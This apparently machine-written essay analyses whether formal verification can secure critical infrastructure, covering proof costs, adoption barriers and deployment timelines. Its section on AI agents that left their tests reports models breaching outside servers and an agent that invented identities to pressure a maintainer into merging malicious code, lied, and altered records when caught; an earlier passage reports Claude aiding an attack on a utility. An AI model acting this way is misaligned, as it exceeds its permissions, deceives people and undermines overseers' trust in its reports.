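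According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, the intruder then tried to attack the utility's operational systems. VPN Central's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems* reports that Dragos, the security company that investigated, found no evidence that the intruder reached them. Claude had identified a management interface for industrial equipment as a valuable target and helped develop a path towards it. A verified firewall of the kind Dalrymple proposed could be placed between the office network and the equipment. It would block commands even from an attacker who controlled the office network, provided that its rules didn't let office computers send them.

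The fourth case was an accident. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. The software ran inside the Windows kernel and tried to read memory outside its permitted area. Memory safety alone might not have helped, because a memory-safe program can respond to an illegal read by stopping, and a program that stops inside the kernel can crash the whole machine. A proof that the program handled every possible update without crashing would have prevented the outage, and a microkernel would have kept the program outside the kernel.

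Formal verification fits this case best of the four, although nobody attacked anything. Verizon would also not count the case as a breach, because nobody stole data.

### AI agents that left their tests

The OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 got in through software flaws. Digital Health Insights reports that Meta disclosed in early August that one of its models had also breached an outside company during a test.

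In another case that July, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer noticed and refused. This was the most serious case in cyber tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that agents had acted on the live internet without permission in 10 of 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards against misuse switched off.

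According to Digital Health Insights, the agent also lied to the maintainer and altered the record when caught. The institute knows of no resulting harm, but Scientific American reports that it had not expected behaviour this severe. Its technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, does not establish how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people. Agents broke out of bounds in 8% of runs, but this doesn't predict how often they would do so in ordinary use, because the institute had set them a hacking task.

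If the malicious code had gone in, everyone who installed the project would have received it from a trusted supplier, as NotPetya's victims did. Proofs could help, because invented identities don't affect a proof checker's result. If the project accepted only changes with a checked proof, a tired or intimidated maintainer couldn't accept code that violates the specification. The agent would instead have to get the specification weakened or find something the specification doesn't cover. A project could ask several people to approve any change to the specification, which would be practical if such changes were rare.

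### From code to people

If software becomes much harder to break into, attackers will probably turn more to people, credentials and physical access. So far, incident records contain only indirect evidence of this. In Mandiant's data, email deception accounted for 22% of intrusions in 2022 and 6% in 2025, while deception by phone became the second most common way in. According to Kutscher, automated controls on email improved and attackers switched to live conversation, which is harder to filter. Mandiant also refined its categories for deception in the latest report, which may explain some of the change.

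So attackers responded to better defences by switching from one way of deceiving people to another, but they kept exploiting software flaws. These flaws have led Mandiant's list for six years, and their share in Verizon's data has risen. We would expect this while software is still full of flaws, so it is weak evidence of what attackers would do if it weren't.

Cloud services may better preview how attackers would get into verified infrastructure, because the provider usually maintains the software and customers have less to patch. SecurityWeek reports that software flaws accounted for only 6% of the cloud intrusions Mandiant investigated. Voice phishing accounted for 23%, access through suppliers 17%, stolen credentials 16%, email phishing 15% and insiders 14%. Two criminal groups that specialise in deceiving staff were behind much of the voice phishing, so these shares may change. But they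 suggest that intrusions can remain common even when few involve software flaws.

Verizon analysed data on 793 malicious users whom Anthropic had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the techniques for getting in that they sought AI help with, 44% involved deceptive messages and 32% software flaws. The share of breaches that began with such messages has barely changed over the past few years, so AI help may not have made them much more successful.

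### What verified access rules could still limit

A verified access rule can't distinguish a thief using a stolen login from its owner, but it can limit what the login allows. For example, a water company could require two engineers to approve any change to how much chlorine it adds. If criminals hold one login in 20 and the thefts are independent, they hold both logins for one pair of engineers in 400. The real share would be higher, because a message that deceives one engineer may well deceive a colleague too.

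Deceived staff are a harder problem because they really are authorised to do what the attacker asks. Mandiant describes a group that phoned help desks, posed as employees and asked for new passwords. A verified system could refuse to reset an administrator's login without a second approval. But an organisation needs some procedure for an administrator who loses a phone on a Sunday night, and an attacker can pretend to be that administrator.

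Proof can do more about misconfiguration. Amazon's tools, for example, use it to check customers' policies. Verizon reports that 37% of organisations in one dataset had an administrator account on a cloud service without a second login check. Among suppliers' cloud accounts, it took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions. Nobody would dispute that administrators need a second login check, so a tool can enforce that rule. Excessive permissions are harder, because somebody has to define them before a proof can begin, and Verizon itself asks what counts as one.

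Some rules limit the damage however the attacker got in. Ransomware, which locks an organisation's data and demands payment, featured in 48% of the breaches Verizon studied, and Kutscher reports that ransomware operators now deliberately destroy backups. He recommends storage that nobody can alter. A specification could require that no request, even from an administrator, deletes a backup less than 30 days old. This rule is about as simple as the conserved total in the transfer program. It would help a victim recover, but it would not stop the attacker from copying the data or physically destroying the storage.

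Verified rules protect least against people who misuse access their jobs require. Most malicious insiders in Mandiant's cases were North Korean IT workers whom companies had hired, and some criminals bribed employees or contractors for their logins. An AI agent with money could do the same, or pay somebody to enter a building and plug in a device. Even seL4's proofs may no longer hold once somebody has tampered with the machine.

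## Cost, expert judgement and the time needed to replace existing software

A proof protects an operator only once the verified software has replaced the old software. For much of the world's infrastructure, this will probably take longer than writing the proofs.

### The installed base

Reliable counts of infrastructure code are hard to find. In finance, the usual measure is the amount of COBOL still running. Reuters put it at about 220 billion lines in 2017, and Micro Focus, which sells COBOL tools, put it at around 800 billion in 2022. Programmers can't have written most of the difference in five years, so at least one estimate is badly wrong. Even the lower figure is about 22 million times the size of the seL4 kernel.

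Power and water companies depend more on C. Galois writes that critical infrastructure relies on millions of lines of old C code. POWER's *Project Glasswing*, an article for the electricity industry, describes grid operators with decades-old control systems and patching cycles that last days. It also cites a security company's finding that the fastest AI-assisted attacks get from first access to stolen data in 25 minutes. *Operationalizing a Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) reports that the count of memory-safety flaws in industrial control systems rose from under 1,000 in 2014 to nearly 3,000 in 2023, though some of that rise may come from people looking harder.

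NIST, the American standards agency, puts the typical life of a component in an industrial control system at 10 to 15 years, compared with 3 to 5 for office computers. Software can last much longer. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office found that the ten federal systems most in need of modernisation were between 8 and 51 years old.

A company that replaces equipment only when it wears out after 15 years replaces about 0.56% of it each month. In the earlier illustration of a race, where attackers find any given flaw at a rate of 5% a month, they would find 90% of the flaws before the company replaced the affected equipment.

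### What experts judge, and how researchers asked them

RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (August 2026) draws on a literature review and extensive discussions with more than two dozen experts from universities, companies and government. Language models were also used for some of the research and drafting. The report argues that ageing software and rapidly advancing AI together create an acute risk, and that the same AI can help defenders if policymakers organise the work. Discussions are a good way to collect considerations, but they don't show how many of the experts hold each view.

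RAND proposes that practitioners meet in cycles of four to six weeks to review the findings of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme, then write guidance for operators who want to start assessing their software with AI. Most operators would therefore begin by looking for flaws in their existing software, well before replacing it.

For *AI Security Priorities*, 14 people from industry, government and civil society rated a list of priorities at a workshop held after interviews with senior experts, and seven others judged how hard each would be to carry out. The paper ranks formal verification of security properties ninth for importance but outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which combines importance with the effort required and how much other people are already doing. The experts may have thought that proofs were too laborious or that enough people were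 already working on them. With so few scorers, a difference of one or two places means little.

The agenda mostly concerns AI companies' own systems. Some of its authors could profit from its advice, including one who co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up whose products fit the recommendation on formal verification. RAND disclosed this to the independent reviewers and asked them to look for any influence on the agenda.

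Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a page on a public voting site, describes a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. AI data centres are an easier case than most, because many are new and a few rich companies own the largest. A favourable result for them wouldn't show that formal methods would also work for a small water company.

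Sella Nevo directs the RAND centre that produced the August paper. In *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), a RAND interview from July, he said there were good reasons to expect AI to favour attackers in the near term, and that defenders would need time to catch up. Nevo is also a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*, and his centre funds the HighVoltage project. Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones.

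### What the measurements imply about cost

Measurements of what a proof costs come from a handful of finished projects, mainly seL4. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* combines the quadratic growth in effort that Heiser describes with a finding that, for parts of seL4, the specification grows roughly in line with the code. The labour for *n* lines of code is then:

20 × (*n* / 10,000)² person-years

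The 20 person-years are the essay's figure for seL4. Heiser's figure of 11 is lower because it leaves out the reusable frameworks. The formula gives these results for some widely used programs:

| Program | Lines of code | Person-years by hand | If AI makes the work 10 times faster | If 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zlib (compresses data) | 55,000 | 600 | 60 | 6 |
| libcurl (transfers files) | 149,000 | 4,400 | 440 | 44 |
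| SQLite (database) | 156,000 | 4,900 | 490 | 49 |
| Linux kernel | 40 million | 320 million | 32 million | 3.2 million |

The essay uses 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the effort needed to write Linux, as its upper limit. From this, it concludes that projects well under 500,000 lines are feasible over the next few years, assuming AI speeds up the work three- to tenfold.

The formula treats each program as if it had no independent parts. Splitting a program into modules would reduce the work, as in Heiser's example. With 16 independent parts, SQLite would take about 310 person-years to verify by hand. Most real programs lie somewhere between these cases. The estimate also leaves out the work of writing specifications and ignores the AI proofs of late 2026. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes the largest batch, which covers the 123 libraries in OSS-Verify.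 At seL4's rate of about 15,000 lines of proof per person-year, people would have needed about 12,000 person-years to write that much. AI proofs are often longer than they need to be, and these cover only a narrow property, so the true saving in labour is smaller, though it still looks far more than tenfold.

### Why proved software goes unused

Even with cheaper proofs, COBOL still lacks a mathematical account. The people who wrote the old programs have also often left, so nobody may know what a correct specification would be. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, by Mike Dodds, opens by distinguishing difficult things from merely expensive ones. AI is moving proofs from difficult to expensive, but a hospital that can't describe what its software should do still has a difficult problem. The start-ups Metz describes in *Cyber Defence* hope to verify software in hours or days, but they too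 need somebody to write the specification first.

Evidence on the shortage of specialists is mixed. Amazon engineers reported in 2015 that colleagues at every level had learned TLA+, a language for checking system designs, in two to three weeks. More recently, according to Kramer and colleagues, Amazon engineers named the steep learning curve and the need for specialised expertise as the main barriers to formal methods. Both reports can be right, because checking a design is much easier than proving that the code implements it correctly.

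Buyers also have weak reasons to pay. In *Operation Patchlight*, Brundage calls the security of open-source code a classic market failure. One attacker can make millions from a flaw, while the benefit of removing it is spread over many users who each count on somebody else to do the work. Even a buyer who pays may not notice the improvement. Pilots of the rebuilt HACMS helicopter said they couldn't tell the difference in flying it, which reflects excellent engineering but makes the added security hard to advertise.

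Liability is unclear too. If a verified filter blocks a genuine emergency command, the operator, the maker and whoever wrote the specification could each blame the others. Kramer and colleagues want the government to offer liability protection to companies that cooperate, while Buterin wants owners to be liable when an AI takes over their equipment. Lawmakers could do both by protecting operators who install approved defences and holding the rest liable, but somebody would have to decide which defences to approve.

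Certification slows replacement in sectors where software failure can kill people. Regulators approve a specific version of aircraft software and of many medical devices, so a maker who replaces the software may have to repeat much of the approval. In the longer run, proofs should help with certification, because the aviation, car, medical and nuclear industries already recommend or require formal methods for some systems.

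Some verified programs have found few users. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web connections, but most companies kept the unverified OpenSSL. To switch, they would have had to rewrite the programs that use OpenSSL, because miTLS's functions have different names and are called differently. Mozilla had a smaller problem when it adopted the HACL* library, whose generated C code didn't follow Firefox's style.

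The verified programs with the most users largely avoided this. Microsoft put its parsers into Windows and Amazon replaced its own authorization program, so each organisation that paid for the proofs already controlled the software. A team that verifies somebody else's library should therefore agree with its maintainers on how they will take over the result.

### Why the Pentagon has used little of DARPA's work

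The American defence department controls its own purchases and had a successful demonstration of verified software by 2017, but Defense News reports that DARPA's tools have reached defence programmes only to a limited extent. The tools include SafeDocs, which makes parsers safer, and Assured Micro Patching, which repairs programs whose source code is missing.

Kathleen Fisher, who was one of the managers of HACMS and later directed the DARPA office that develops these tools, blames slow adoption on "learned helplessness". She says officials believe they can't prevent serious flaws, so they pay billions of dollars to fix them after an attack. She adds that managers tend to wait because DARPA hasn't solved the whole problem. Adoption also depends on whether each military service funds and prioritises it.

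Fisher says that much of the technology is ready. But DARPA is funding a 42-month programme called PROVERS to make formal methods usable by ordinary engineers with little disruption to their work, which suggests that the tools do not yet suit those engineers well. Managers who waited may have done so partly out of habit and partly because they judged the tools reasonably.

DARPA has responded by lowering the cost of trying the tools. Its Capstone programme offers matching funds to military platforms that adopt them and will collect the lessons in a guide. *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques* (Daigle, 2025) reports that Fisher announced seed money for defence companies to work with the toolmakers, measure the tools' effect and estimate the effort of integrating them. This would produce the kind of cost data that is now missing. At the same event, DARPA's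 deputy director declared it "the last day of the cyber-vulnerability era", but that era had not ended a year and a half later.

### Four routes compared

An operator with old software can prove it correct, rewrite it in a memory-safe language, put a small verified filter in front of it, or isolate it on a verified kernel.

| Route | Main cost | Evidence on speed | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
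| Prove the existing code | Specifications, plus proofs that grow quickly with size | Four weeks with AI for Signal's library, years by hand for seL4 | Everything outside the proved program |
| Rewrite in a memory-safe language | Programmers' time and retesting | Six years for a large change in Android | Errors of logic |
| Verified filter | Rules and installation at each site | No finished example at scale | Whatever the rules allow, and routes around the filter |
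| Isolation on a verified kernel | Redesign into partitions | Four and a half years of research for HACMS | Each partition's own contents, and the hardware |

Proving existing code correct suits small libraries that many systems share, because users get the benefit through an ordinary update. It is poorly suited to a power company's control software, because few other organisations run the same code and the company would bear the whole cost.

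Google's experience with Android is the best measurement for rewriting. Google concentrated on new code and the riskiest old code, and memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% in six years. If the number of other flaws stayed the same, memory-safety flaws fell by 90%, from 76 to about 8 for every 24 other flaws. Other organisations can copy this without any proofs, but American and allied cyber agencies expect the move to memory-safe languages to take each company years. DARPA's TRACTOR programme aims to speed up the move by translating C into Rust automatically, but Kramer and colleagues described it in January 2026 as in its early days.

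Installing a filter at many sites takes more work than proving it correct. At seL4's rate of 770 lines per person-year, proving a 3,000-line filter by hand would take about four person-years, and AI should reduce that. If fitting it took an engineer two weeks at each of 10,000 sites, installation would take about 400 person-years, most of it spent learning which commands each site actually uses. A filter is still the fastest way to protect equipment that nobody can rewrite, because the old machine behind it stays unchanged.

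Isolation needs a natural boundary inside the system, as the pump controller had, and is easiest in a new system. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built sites for running AI models, with strict partitions, verified protocols between them and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. In exchange for security, the design accepts limited connectivity and fixed software. A company can plan around those limits in a new building, but a working hospital usually can't.

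Most operators could sensibly install filters first, require isolation when they next buy equipment, and leave proofs of shared libraries to their maintainers.

### Public programmes and money

DARPA runs most of the American programmes. Besides PROVERS and TRACTOR, these include V-SPELLS, which develops tools for replacing an old program piece by piece with verified parts that are sure to fit the rest. The military services were testing V-SPELLS in early 2026. PROVERS was about halfway through in January 2026, so it should end around autumn 2027.

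In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems instead looked for flaws to patch. They found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 61% of the planted flaws. DARPA has released the systems as open source.

Further plans depend on political decisions. Kramer and colleagues propose a task force of experts from national laboratories and industry to help write verified software for "Section 9" companies, the US label for companies where a cyberattack could cause a regional or national catastrophe. They also propose direct funding or tax credits for these companies' work on their networks. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges Congress to fund open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. It also recommends that the executive branch set priorities and share security guidance, as a White House executive order of June 2026 begins to spell out.

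ARIA's programme in Britain is also publicly funded, but the largest potential sum is private. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend up to billions of dollars on resilience of every kind, and formal verification will have to compete with cheaper measures for that money.

### When a meaningful share could be in place

The Pentagon's move to "zero trust" gives some idea of how long a large, well-funded organisation takes to reorganise its networks. Zero trust means checking every user and request and dividing the network into segments, so it resembles the filter and isolation routes. The Pentagon's target for its office systems is 2027. For industrial equipment, recent statements suggest 2030 for some systems and several years later for others. The move requires no proofs, so the time goes into planning, buying and installing.

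Suppose equipment lasts *L* years, its owners replace it evenly over time, and a fraction *b* of them choose a verified product when they do. Verified equipment reaches half of the total after *L*/(2*b*) years, provided that *b* is at least a half. This time ranges from *L*/2 years if every owner chooses a verified product to *L* years if half of them do.

Routers and firewalls last 5 to 10 years, and this estimate assumes that verified models become widely available between 2029 and 2032. If they arrive in 2029, every buyer chooses them and devices last 5 years, half of installed devices would be verified by about 2032. If they arrive in 2032, only half of buyers choose them and devices last 10 years, that would take until 2042. Certification might delay the first verified industrial controllers to between 2030 and 2035. Controllers last 10 to 15 years, so under the same assumptions about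 buyers, half of them would be verified sometime between 2035 and 2050.

| Change | Plausible date for reaching half |
|---|---|
| Memory-safety proofs for the most widely shared open-source libraries | 2027–2030 |
| Verified filters at the most critical operators | 2030–2036 |
| Verified software in internet-facing devices | 2032–2042 |
| Verified software in industrial controllers | 2035–2050 |

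These ranges are rough judgements. The first assumes that maintainers accept proofs like those of OSS-Verify and keep them up to date, and the second follows the Pentagon's schedule. Core banking software in COBOL has no row because the tools needed to begin don't exist.

The fraction *b* of buyers who choose verified equipment matters more than the speed of proof. If *b* is 40%, the verified share never passes 40%, even if the proofs cost nothing. Regulation could raise *b*, and American rules already impose cybersecurity standards on pipelines, railways and the main electricity transmission companies. But Kramer and colleagues point out that federal standards don't cover water or local electricity distribution, which the states regulate, and they expect substantial political resistance to changing that.
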